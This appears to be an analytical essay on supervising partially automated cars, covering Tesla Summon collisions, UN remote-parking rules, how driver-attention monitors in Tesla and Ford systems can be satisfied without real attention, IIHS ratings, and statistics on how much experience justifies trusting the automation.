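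In a car park, many obstacles are closer than 1.5 metres. A Model Y is about 1.9 metres wide, so two of them centred in adjacent 9-foot American bays are about 0.8 metres apart. If one swings out at an angle of 20 degrees, 1.5 metres of travel brings it half a metre closer to the other. To avoid scraping the other car, the user would have to release the button while the gap was still more than half a metre. At that point, a car about to hit its neighbour looks much like one that will clear it easily. A user who released the button every time the cars came this close would rarely get the car out of the space.

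Two kinds of failure can lead to the same Summon collision. A user who releases the button as soon as the car makes a mistake, but too late for it to stop, has supervised as well as anyone could, so the problem is the task. Bainbridge's remark about the monitor's impossible task applies almost literally here, and Parasuraman and Riley would call giving users such a task abuse by the designers. A user who watches the car roll ten metres towards a parked van and keeps pressing the button is much more likely to be over-trusting the car.

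Over-trust can still play a part in the first kind of crash, by influencing the decision to start the session. Anyone who presses the button with a post 1 metre behind the car is relying on the car alone for that metre, whether they realise it or not, and watching more carefully afterwards cannot make up for a bad decision to start. A well-calibrated user would start the session there only if they trusted the car to detect the post without help.

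In *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla how many seconds before impact the user released the button in each crash. A user who let go half a second before impact had noticed the danger too late, while one who never let go may have trusted the car, looked elsewhere or been unable to see the obstacle. The agency did not include these times in its closing summary, so outsiders cannot say how many of the 97 crashes an attentive user could have prevented.

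The letter also included questions about app delays, fisheye distortion in the camera images, and any research Tesla had used on reaction times and on operating a car from outside. The closing summary does not cover any such research.

### Snow on the cameras and a gate across the exit

NHTSA described three crashes in which the user sent no command to stop. In two of them, snow partly or fully covered the car's forward-facing cameras as it crossed a car park. Summon did not detect the blockage, and each car hit an unoccupied parked vehicle. The users could have seen the blockage in the app's camera pictures, but neither user stopped or paused the car.

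These cases look more like over-trust than one in which a car hits a post within its first metre of travel. The cars had already set off across the car park, so the users probably had some time to notice the white patch in the picture. They may have assumed that a car with blocked cameras would not move, much as a driver in fog may expect FSD to give a warning. But a user who followed Tesla's advice to watch the car directly might not have been looking at the pictures. NHTSA's summary does not include where either user was looking or how long the snow had been visible in the app.

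In the third crash, a car did not stop for a gate arm across the exit lane of a garage, and the user again sent no command to stop. A lowered arm is easy to see from nearby, but the user may have expected the car to stop for it or the arm to rise. Both are reasonable guesses until the last couple of metres, when releasing the button may no longer stop the car in time.

Tesla sent six software updates to the affected cars during the investigation:

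| Date | Updates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | 2 | Detect blocked cameras |
| 20 January 2025 | 1 | Miss fewer blockages caused by snow or condensation |
| 30 January 2025 | 1 | Miss fewer blockages caused by snow or condensation |
| 6 February 2025 | 1 | Respond better to moving gates, using a neural network that maps which space around the car is occupied |
| 20 November 2025 | 1 | Add object detections from a separate neural network |

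All six updates improve what the car detects, but none, as NHTSA describes them, shortens the stopping delay or gives the user a fuller view. Improving detection is probably the right priority for obstacles within 1.5 metres, because only the car can react quickly enough to avoid them.

NHTSA's description of the problem changed in the same direction. It opened the case out of concern that users did "not have enough time to react", but when it closed the case, it attributed the incidents to limits in how the system surveyed its surroundings and responded to gates and blocked cameras. The updates address those limits, but the problem of reaction time remains for any car that a person stops by phone. NHTSA had asked Tesla how much each update reduced the crash rate, but its summary gives no rate from before or after the updates.

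### Parking from the driver's seat

With Autopark, the driver stays at the wheel with a foot near the brake, which shortens the delay. Assuming the same speed and braking as in the Summon example, and the 0.7-second reaction time used earlier for a driver whose foot was ready, the car travels about 0.9 metres before stopping instead of 1.5. The driver can also use the mirrors, look over a shoulder and feel the car start to turn.

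But 0.9 metres is still a long way when parking, because a car that parks itself between two others is supposed to end up closer than that to at least one of them. The driver watches the gap shrink to 50 centimetres, then 40, and has to judge whether the car will stop at 30 as usual. By the time the car has clearly gone too far, there is no room left to correct it. A cautious driver can brake early and finish parking by hand, but that removes most of the point of the feature.

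InsideEVs reports that a Tesla owner wrote on a forum that their car had hit another car while using Autopark. The owner asked Tesla for a credit towards FSD, but Tesla refused, saying that "the customer is always responsible for controlling the vehicle" while using Autopark, Autopilot or Summon. Another owner wrote that their car had scratched its wings while leaving the garage with Summon. Two forum posts don't show how often this happens, and neither makes clear whether the owner had time to intervene. Tesla's answer makes the driver responsible for the damage even if they had no time to correct the car's error.

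Other makers' remote parking aids often require less from the user. Williams, in *Tesla's New 'Actual Smart Summon' Can Come To You*, compares Dumb Summon with the remote parking on better-equipped Hyundais and Kias, which also moves the car forward and back. When a car can only go straight ahead or straight back, the user knows its path and can check it before pressing anything. With Actually Smart Summon, the user also has to predict the route. They can look behind the car, see nothing there, and then watch it turn towards a post at the side.

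The international standard ISO 20900 (ISO, 2019) distinguishes parking systems supervised by a driver in the driver's seat from those supervised by a remote driver who keeps the car within their line of sight. Summon fits the second description only if the user follows Tesla's advice.

The collisions above do not show how carefully people check a parking system when it works. Watching the car may not prevent a collision if the user expects it to stop by itself, as on Volvo's test track. Parking could produce that expectation quickly, because a regular user sees the car stop short of something almost every time. InsideEVs mentions a YouTuber who uses Dumb Summon almost every day when leaving the gym. He tells viewers to know their surroundings and always be ready to take control, but months of uneventful exits from the same car park are weak evidence that he still checks behind the car. A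 researcher could test whether regular users still check by placing a soft obstacle, which the car cannot detect, behind their cars and recording when they let go of the button.

### Limits on remote parking outside the United States

Tesla chose the distance of 85 metres. In many other countries, the rules for remote parking come from *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers steering equipment. The 2018 text sets a maximum distance of 6 metres between the car and the remote control, and a maximum speed of 10 km/h. The driver must hold the control continuously, and the car must stop immediately if the driver lets go, moves out of range or loses the signal. Any system that also controls the accelerator or brakes must be able to detect obstacles, such as vehicles or pedestrians, and stop to avoid a collision.

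Six metres is close enough to walk round the car and look behind it, but the car still needs room to stop. At 10 km/h, with the same 1.3-second delay and braking as before, it travels about 4.9 metres after the user sees a problem. The requirement to detect obstacles matters more when they are close, because a person with a phone cannot stop the car in time. Tesla warns American owners that Actually Smart Summon "may not stop for all objects", so they may still have to stop the car themselves.

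Tesla restricted Actually Smart Summon when it brought the feature to Europe in November 2024. Vlad (2024), in *Tesla's Actually Smart Summon arrives in Europe with limitations*, reports that the car could travel only about 15 to 20 metres, with the user within 6 metres. The Hong Kong Transport Department sets a shorter limit of 12 metres for remote parking systems and requires them to avoid obstacles in the car's path.

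Carmakers and their suppliers want the UN to raise the 6-metre limit to 15 metres. According to their proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, radio signals measure distance poorly in garages, so manufacturers have to leave a safety margin, and in practice the driver can stand only 2 or 3 metres away. The industry also argues that a longer range would let drivers stay in one place and choose a position with a better view. That could be true of a long car in a narrow garage, where someone close to the rear bumper cannot see the front.

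They also argue, less convincingly, that longer-range systems have been in use for years "without negative feedback or identified safety threats", as quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, an entry for a later version of the proposal. NHTSA also had little negative feedback about Actually Smart Summon until it asked Tesla for its records. At a meeting in May 2026, experts recalled that the 6-metre limit came from the need for a line of sight. Canada's expert asked for more data and raised the possibility of misuse, and Norway's pointed out that obstacles could be in the way.

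The UN working party adopted an amended version of the proposal in September 2026, and a final vote is due in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026). The working party agreed to Japan's request for continued collection of accident data and for information on how users' behaviour changes. The American investigation lacked this evidence, which would be more useful if researchers gathered some of it before the limit changes, for comparison.

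UN delegates have also considered accepting the driver's continuous movement, instead of a held button, as a sign of attention (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, 2021). The British expert asked how such a driver would know how to stop the car. A driver who is walking is awake and nearby, but may be looking at something else. In March 2026, the UN voted 34 to none (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, 2025) to adopt an amendment that lets the driver slow or stop the car earlier than the system intends. This could help a driver who is unsure about a gap, because slowing the car gives them more time to judge it without abandoning the manoeuvre.

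China appears to have gone further, although the details come from second-hand accounts rather than a published rule. After its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met carmakers in April 2025, InsideEVs reported a ban on driverless parking and retrieval systems such as Smart Summon. The consultancy APCO Worldwide, relying on notes from the meeting, wrote that carmakers would have to disable automated valet parking, smart summon and remote control. The notes leave unclear whether the ministry meant every remote function, including moving a car a short distance straight out of a tight space.

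The ministry has since been working on formal standards. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) describes rules that take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover single-lane, multilane and navigation-assisted driving, but does not mention parking. Parking is due to get a separate mandatory standard, and the ministry planned to complete the public consultation on it in 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). When carmakers told the UN that China sets no maximum range for remote parking, China's expert replied that their account of the situation in China was inaccurate.

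## What steering sensors, driver cameras and lockouts achieve

A Summon button can detect that someone is pressing it, but not whether that person is watching the car. The monitors inside the car have a similar weakness. They detect signs that usually accompany attention, such as force on the steering wheel or eyes facing forward, but drivers can produce these signs without paying attention. How well the monitors work therefore depends largely on what drivers learn to do to avoid warnings.

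### Hands and eyes

The kind of steering sensor Autopilot used measures torque, or turning force. A driver reading a message may satisfy it by tugging the wheel now and then. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) analysed interviews with users of Autopilot and FSD Beta and found that some had accidentally switched the automation off by applying the wrong amount of torque. Drivers had to pull hard enough for the sensor to detect it but not so hard that they overrode the automation.

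A cabin camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, so it can detect when they are looking at their lap instead of the road. This is much better evidence of attention than a steering sensor provides, but it doesn't measure whether drivers understand what they see. The Volvo drivers who watched their car hit a rubbish bag would have passed any gaze check.

Some owners deliberately defeat both kinds of check.

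### What drivers learn from warnings and lockouts

When a monitor detects inattention, the car usually displays a message, then adds sound or vibration, and finally slows down. A lockout also prevents the driver from using the automation again for some time. IIHS defines a lockout as lasting for the rest of the drive, but Tesla can suspend FSD for longer. Five attention violations can lead to a suspension, according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025).

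Experiments on Volvo's test track provide some of the best evidence that warnings can keep drivers' eyes on the road. In the second experiment, which introduced reminders, drivers stopped taking long looks away from the road. But those drivers had also read a manual, and a researcher triggered the reminders and may have judged attention better than a car's software would.

The drivers who borrowed Teslas for a month and used them on public roads learned to respond before the chimes began, but they also took their hands off the wheel more often.

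If a brief tug on the wheel prevents a lockout, drivers will learn to tug the wheel, whether or not they look at the road. In the trial, the threat of a lockout had less effect on one driver, who accounted for most of the lockouts. The trial had no group without warnings or lockouts, so it can't show how much worse the drivers would have behaved without them.

### Ford's camera and two fatal crashes

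Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-free mode that monitors the driver with a camera instead of a steering sensor. It works at up to 80 mph, and only on certain mapped highways with entry and exit ramps, so a driver could not use it on a road like US-27A, where the Williston crash happened. After that crash, the NTSB asked other carmakers to adopt both safeguards, better driver monitoring and limits on where the system works. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 in which drivers using BlueCruise killed three people.

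The camera sits on top of the steering column. If the driver looks away from the windscreen for five continuous seconds, the car warns them, usually with a chime. If they still don't look up, the warnings become more urgent, and the car eventually slows to 10 km/h or stops. But a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the five-second timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 would spend 96 per cent of the time looking away and never get a warning.

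On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in this mode hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph. The Honda's driver died. The Ford driver told police he had been following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked back and forth between the car's central screen and the road:

| Where he looked | Time |
|---|---|
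| Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 seconds |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He spent four of those five seconds looking at the screen, yet the monitor classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each glance at the road was long enough to reset the timer but, in the NTSB's view, too short for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard.

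The car had warned the driver twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. At 75 mph, a car covers about 270 metres in eight seconds, twice the distance it needs to stop if reaction time and braking are the same as in the earlier examples. A car ahead of him swerved round the Honda shortly before the crash, so it may have blocked his view of the Honda when the second warning came. But the NTSB found that he had an adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and respond. The warning got him to look up, but he soon went back to the screen.

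He may also have expected more help than the car could give. Ford designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. This was because signs and bridges can look like stopped vehicles at long range, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. The automatic emergency braking was on but did not activate either.

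On 3 March, another Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The monitor recorded her looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. An image taken two seconds before impact showed her holding a rectangular object, probably at the top of the steering wheel.

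NTSB investigators put a test driver in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The monitor consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen, so the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without getting a warning. The board considers it likely that she did, but alcohol could also explain why someone facing the road failed to react. Ford did not design the camera to detect drowsiness or impairment. A separate Ford feature monitors steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only when the driver is steering by hand.

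The NTSB blamed both crashes partly on the drivers' overreliance on automation. It still considers gaze monitoring with torque sensing better than torque sensing alone, which seems right. The San Antonio driver's brief glances up resemble the Tesla drivers' tugs on the wheel, but five seconds of data can't show whether he had learned that a glance would satisfy the monitor.

### Stricter rules for cameras

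Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets tougher requirements for its top ratings. The table compares these requirements with Ford's system and with what IIHS requires for a "good" grade on attention reminders.

| | First warning after looking away continuously | Distance covered at 70 mph | Repeated short glances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, top ratings | 3 seconds | 94 metres | Must detect 10 seconds of looking away within any 30 |
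| BlueCruise in the 2022 Mach-E | 5 seconds | 156 metres | No warning |
| IIHS, "good" reminders | 10 seconds at most, in two forms such as sight and sound | 313 metres | No requirement |

Euro NCAP's rule for short glances resets the count only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds. A driver can still look away for 2.9 seconds, look back for two and repeat indefinitely. That driver would spend 59 per cent of the time looking away, a lot for someone supervising a car but much less than Ford's timer allowed.

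It is less clear that the stricter rule would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the ten-second limit. But if he looked at the road for two seconds between the two warnings, the count would have restarted, and a further warning might have come too late. He also went back to the screen after the warnings he did get.

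The European Union has required distraction warning systems in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. These systems must work even when the driver is steering by hand. In countries that apply it, UN Regulation No. 171 requires cars with Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate warnings if not.

The United States has no equivalent standard. In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitors that warn drivers when their short glances away from the road add up, and that can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. The board had already asked for performance standards in 2020. In July 2025 NHTSA told the board that it had enough expertise to develop them without SAE International, which had shown little interest in helping.

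### What the IIHS ratings measure

IIHS began rating the safeguards of Level 2 systems in 2024. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) describes tests in seven categories. In one test, the driver's head faces forward while their eyes stay on the centre of the steering wheel, and the car has 15 seconds to give a warning. IIHS runs most tests three times and counts the worst result.

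A system gets up to 30 penalty points each for poor driver monitoring, attention reminders and emergency procedures. For a "good" grade in emergency procedures, the car must slow down, call for help and lock the driver out of the system. A system also gets up to 50 points if drivers can use it without a seat belt, or with automatic emergency braking or lane departure warnings switched off. The remaining categories carry 10 points or fewer. A total below 10 is rated good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and 50 or more poor.

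IIHS's list had 14 systems in January 2026, with one rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The totals below come from applying the penalty points to the published grades.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Safety features | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Good | 21 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Acceptable | 45 |
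| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | 46 |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Poor | 73 |
| Tesla FSD Beta | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 110 |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | 125 |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | 130 |

No system earned a good grade for driver monitoring in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. A good grade requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes, head and hands. The researcher who led the ratings programme said that many cars did not adequately monitor whether drivers were looking at the road or ready to take control.

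The overall rating doesn't reliably show how well a car monitors its driver. Super Cruise is rated marginal overall, even though its driver monitoring is rated poor. BlueCruise is rated poor overall, but it and Ford's other system have the best driver-monitoring grades on the list. Fifty of BlueCruise's 73 points come from safety features, and without those points it would have been rated acceptable. The NTSB wrote that IIHS had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, which is true of its driver monitoring but not of its overall rating.

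One reason for those 50 points is that drivers can switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. Neither driver in the two fatal crashes had done this. The crashes instead exposed weaknesses in BlueCruise's monitoring, which had compared well with that of other systems. IIHS's eye-tracking test would not reveal the weakness in Ford's timer, because the test driver never glances back at the road.

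The two Tesla ratings apply to software version 2023.7.10, which predates recall 23V838 and FSD (Supervised), so they are weak evidence about the monitoring in Tesla's current cars.

Ratings can influence carmakers even though they have no legal force. IIHS says its ratings have already sped up the adoption of more persistent seat belt reminders. But the first feature against risky driving that it will add to the criteria for its top award is a system that warns about or limits speeding, not attention monitoring.

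### Steering that drivers can share

All these monitors are designed to detect drivers who have already stopped paying attention, whereas cooperative steering is meant to keep drivers involved. It lets the driver adjust the car's position in the lane, for example to leave more room for a truck, while lane-centring stays on. Eleven of the 14 systems that IIHS rated got a good grade for this. Super Cruise and both Tesla systems got a poor one because their lane-centring switches off when the driver steers, and the driver has to restart it.

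The NTSB cites research suggesting that cooperative steering, which lets the driver move the wheel with less force, works partly because it is less precise. The car wanders slightly within its lane, and drivers who notice this are less inclined to leave everything to the automation. Carmakers may be reluctant to sell a car that seems to steer less well, even if it makes drivers more careful.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers are more inclined to take an active role in cars that let them steer along with the automation. In the Delft simulator experiment, drivers who were already steering with the automation reacted sooner when it failed. But shared steering helps only if drivers use it. BlueCruise allows cooperative steering, yet the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver appeared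 to be resting her forearms on it. The benefit the NTSB describes is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

### Tesla and phones

Tesla has moved towards allowing drivers to look away more. At its annual meeting in November 2025, Musk said the company would soon feel comfortable with drivers multitasking, according to Fortune (2025). On 4 December, he answered that drivers could text while using FSD version 14.2.1, depending on the traffic. EVXL notes that every state except Montana bans texting while driving, and that the driver is legally responsible.

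Musk did not explain how long drivers could look at a phone or what traffic conditions would change that. If the traffic the car detects determines how closely it monitors the driver, the design has a serious weakness, because the same error could cause both the driving software and the driver monitoring to fail. A car that fails to detect a stopped truck may treat the road ahead as empty and let the driver keep texting when the driver most needs to look up.

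There is a case for adjusting warnings to traffic, because constant reminders on an empty road can annoy drivers and teach them to respond without thinking, as drivers seem to have done in the borrowed Teslas. A safer version would require more attention in difficult places but never less than a fixed minimum. The NTSB similarly criticizes BlueCruise for not lowering its alert thresholds in the Philadelphia work zone.

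Lenient driver monitoring also affects what owners believe about the car. Tesla tells them to stay attentive, but a driver who texts for several seconds without a warning may reasonably conclude that the car can drive unsupervised for that long.

### Training, displays of confidence and estimates of trust

Unlike monitoring, training is meant to correct drivers' expectations rather than their behavior. The evidence for training alone is not encouraging. On Volvo's test track, drivers who had attended a class on the car's limits crashed almost as often as those who had only read a manual. The people who borrowed Teslas still learned to take their hands off the wheel between alerts, despite their training.

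The NTSB regards familiarity with a system as only a first step, because drivers keep revising their view of the system as they use it. It found that a lack of familiarity played no part in either BlueCruise crash. Training also can't cover limits that the carmaker leaves out of the manual. Memorising the manual would not have taught the San Antonio driver that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

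A display of the system's confidence in its reading of the road ahead could give drivers more timely information. It would help most when the system can detect a problem, such as losing track of the lane markings. It would not help with silent failures, in which the system is wrong but its confidence is high. Tesla's "FSD Degraded" message is a crude version already in use on public roads.

Some researchers want the car to estimate how much its driver trusts it and adapt its warnings. A driver who trusts the car too much might get an earlier request to take over, while one who is struggling to understand it might get more explanation. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, developed a model for this using 16 people in a simulated Level 3 car. It updates the estimate of trust once a second:

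T(k+1) = aT(k) + bd(k) + c

Here T is trust on a scale from 0 to 1, and k counts the seconds. The term d is 1 when the car is in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The numbers a, b and c differ from person to person. Similar equations describe how risky the drive seems and how hard the person is working. In the model, people use the automation if their trust is above a personal threshold, the risk seems low enough, or their workload is high enough.

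Suppose that for one driver a is 0.98, b is −0.006 and c is 0.016. On an ordinary road, this driver's trust settles at 0.8. In a construction zone, it falls towards 0.5. If the threshold is 0.6, trust drops below it after 55 seconds. The model then predicts that the driver will take over, unless low risk or a high workload gives them another reason to leave the automation on.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, extended the method and tested it on 20 people. It now estimates trust as a range instead of a single figure, which is sensible when the car has so little information. It bases the estimate on whether the automation is on and on occasional ratings that participants gave at junctions. For most participants, its estimates were consistent with the data at least 75 per cent of the time, and it was better than two simpler or more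 conventional methods at predicting whether they would use the automation.

These experiments are a long way from preventing over-trust in a Tesla. The simulated automation never made a mistake, so even complete trust in it would not have led to a crash. The model also predicts whether drivers will switch the automation on, but the main danger in a Level 2 car is that they leave it on and stop checking it. Drivers would soon tire of rating their trust at every junction, and those who ignore warnings may not answer carefully.

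To calibrate a driver's trust, a car would have to estimate its own reliability at that moment as well as how much the driver trusts it. In the glare and fog crashes, FSD often did not detect that its cameras' view had deteriorated. A car that missed this would have no basis for warning a driver who trusted it completely.

Jeevanandam and Jain did not adapt any warnings in their experiment. They list ten earlier methods for estimating what a person is thinking or feeling while using automation, and the only one they describe as tested in on-road driving estimated workload, not trust. A road test of adaptive warnings would have to compare them with ordinary ones over several months and measure whether drivers looked up sooner before hazards the car had missed.

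## How much experience justifies relying on the system

No Tesla displays how reliable it is at a given moment, so owners judge mainly by what they have seen it do. An owner who has used Summon 200 times without hitting anything has some evidence that it works. The rule of three gives the highest plausible failure rate for such a record.

### Three divided by the number of uses

Let r be the chance that the system fails on any one use, and assume that each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − r)^n. The rule comes from finding the value of r that makes this chance 5 per cent:

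(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so:

r ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one owner in 20 would get through n uses without a failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound, and the true rate may be far below it.

After 200 clean Summon sessions, an owner can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 1.5 per cent, or one in 67 sessions. Even if the car hit something at a rate of once in 200 sessions, 37 per cent of owners would have a clean record after 200. If NHTSA's 159 Summon incidents came from two million sessions, a rate of one in 12,600, an owner would need about 38,000 clean sessions, or 52 years at two a day, to confirm from personal use with the same confidence that the rate is no higher.

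When a careful owner stops a session early because the car is getting close to a post, that session is neither a success nor a failure. Leaving such sessions out of the count excludes the hardest ones.

Measuring the risk of death takes many more miles, because road deaths are so rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their work, a developer would have to drive the cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance,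 and an owner who drives 10,000 miles a year would take 27,500 years.

### Clear-weather miles and fog

The rule assumes that every use is an equally good test, which is rarely true of driving. An owner might have driven 10,000 miles on FSD without a failure, 100 of them in fog. The upper bound on the failure rate is one in about 3,300 miles for the whole record, but one in about 33 miles for fog, because the other 9,900 miles provide almost no evidence of how well the cameras work in fog.

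Repeating a route has a similar effect. After 500 commutes through the same junction, an owner knows a good deal about how the car handles it in ordinary traffic, but has hardly tested the car at other junctions. When a fellow engineer thought a million test miles might be enough to compare crash rates, Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the cars would have to cover those miles "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers in the comparison. Conditions matter particularly for automated cars. RAND, the research organisation that published Kalra and Paddock's report, expected bad weather and complex surroundings to give them trouble.

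Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations in which a driver has been able to assess the system, rather than by time or distance. They describe an on-road study in which 15 people read the relevant part of the owner's manual, then used adaptive cruise control for the first time, driving the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, and they forgot limits that they had read about but never met on the road.

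Five drives without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 45 per cent. The rule of three (3/n) would give 60 per cent, but the exact formula is more accurate for so few drives. These drivers' trust therefore settled long before they could have learned anything about rare failures. They may have been right to trust the cruise control, but their own five drives were not enough to establish that.

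Variety is hard to count, though, because, as Walker and colleagues concede, researchers have not agreed on what makes one situation different from another for a driver. A wet roundabout at dusk could count as a new situation or as the same situation as any other roundabout. They also think varied experience can help drivers make better guesses about new situations, so mileage alone understates how good an owner's evidence is if they have used FSD in rain, in roadworks and on unfamiliar roads.

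Past miles are also less informative if the driver wasn't watching. Someone who was reading messages learns only that there was no crash, not how close the car came to one. Walker and colleagues therefore describe other activities as a possible barrier to calibrating trust. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that software updates can also change what a car does well. Some of the experience an owner gained with an earlier version may therefore no longer apply.

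### When watching is worth the effort

Even with a good estimate of the failure rate, a driver would need to know how low it has to be before looking away makes sense. Watching is worthwhile as long as

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance per mile that the car needs help, and d is the chance that a watching driver then prevents the loss. L is the size of the loss, and c is the burden of staying attentive for a mile. This trade-off underlies the debate over how often an ideal supervisor would check a machine.

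If d is 0.9 and L is $50,000, watching a car that needs help once in 10,000 miles saves an average of $4.50 a mile, or $270 an hour at 60 mph. If the car needs help once in a million miles, watching saves $2.70 an hour.

A driver who would pay $20 an hour to avoid having to watch should therefore keep watching in the first case but, counting only these costs, could stop in the second. The break-even point is one failure in 135,000 miles. By the rule of three, the driver would need 405,000 miles without a failure to show that the car is at least that good, which would take about 40 years at 10,000 miles a year. Nobody can gather that much evidence from their own driving, and the software would change many times in that period.

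p also varies from mile to mile. A car that needs help once in a million miles overall might need it once every 1,000 miles in fog, where watching would be worth $2,700 an hour. It makes sense to concentrate hardest in difficult places, but this variation is a poor reason to look away elsewhere, because the driver doesn't know p for the road ahead.

In some situations watching achieves little. If a post is one metre behind a reversing car, a Summon user can't release the button in time to prevent a collision, so d is close to zero. The product p × d × L may then be tiny even though a collision is quite likely, and the sensible decision is to drive the car manually. In two experiments on Volvo's test track, 28 per cent of drivers hit an object even though they were looking at it, so d was about 0.72.

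### Losses that fall on other people

A driver estimating L will probably think of their own car and injuries. But in the crash near Key Largo, the people who suffered most were standing beside a parked SUV. They had not chosen to rely on Autopilot and did not benefit from the driver being able to look for his phone.

If a serious crash costs other people $450,000 on average, on top of the driver's own $50,000, then L is $500,000. At one failure in a million miles, watching is worth $27 an hour instead of $2.70. A driver who values not having to watch at $20 an hour would stop watching if they counted only their own loss, but would keep watching if they also counted the loss to others.

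Insurance widens the gap. An owner with a $1,000 deductible who considered only money would value watching at $5.40 an hour, even if the car needed help once in 10,000 miles. Most people are more careful than that because they fear being injured or killing someone, but those fears won't be strong in someone who already believes the car will drive safely.

For Summon, the owner's private calculation appears to favour not watching even more strongly. With one incident in 12,600 sessions, a $1,000 repair and an even chance of stopping the car in time, watching a session saves the owner about 4 cents, while a minute of attention at $20 an hour costs 33 cents. But this leaves out injuries to other people, including children in car parks. NHTSA found no injuries, but two million sessions without one would exclude only injury rates above about one in 667,000. If injuring a child counts as a loss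 of $10 million, watching could still be worth up to $7.50 a session. Users were also supposed to be watching during those sessions, so the risk could be higher when nobody is.

These dollar figures are only illustrations. The driver chooses how closely to watch the system, but other road users bear part of the risk without being asked. That is a good argument for a legal duty to supervise.

### Tesla's evidence from the whole fleet

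Tesla's customers together drive enough miles to detect failures that no single owner could. They drove 1.9 billion miles on FSD in North America, according to Tesla's published 2025 data. At the average rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driving that far would cause about 21 deaths, so the shortage of miles that Kalra and Paddock described no longer applies to the fleet as a whole.

Tesla's safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles on FSD, against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, as Electrek reported. The rates differ eightfold, but they are based on different kinds of crashes. Tesla counts a collision in its own cars as major if an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset deploys. For the national average, it used a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, which can happen without an airbag deploying.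 Tesla chose that sample because it thought the severity matched its own definition most closely. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators draw on a Reuters investigation to object that Tesla could have used federal data on airbag deployments instead.

The average American car is also more than 12 years old and often lacks automatic emergency braking. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that anyone who wants to know whether to switch FSD on should compare it with the same sort of car driven by hand. Tesla agrees that comparing cars within its own fleet is the most direct method. Its strongest case is therefore in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting the approval of FSD in Europe, which compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as emergency braking:

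| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, by hand | Share of FSD miles | Share of miles by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 22% | 33% |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 4% | 11% |

FSD has the lower crash rate on every type of road, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. Both groups of cars report crashes in the same way. Tesla also spent several months checking the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. This partly answers Koopman's 2025 complaint that outsiders could not review Tesla's figures.

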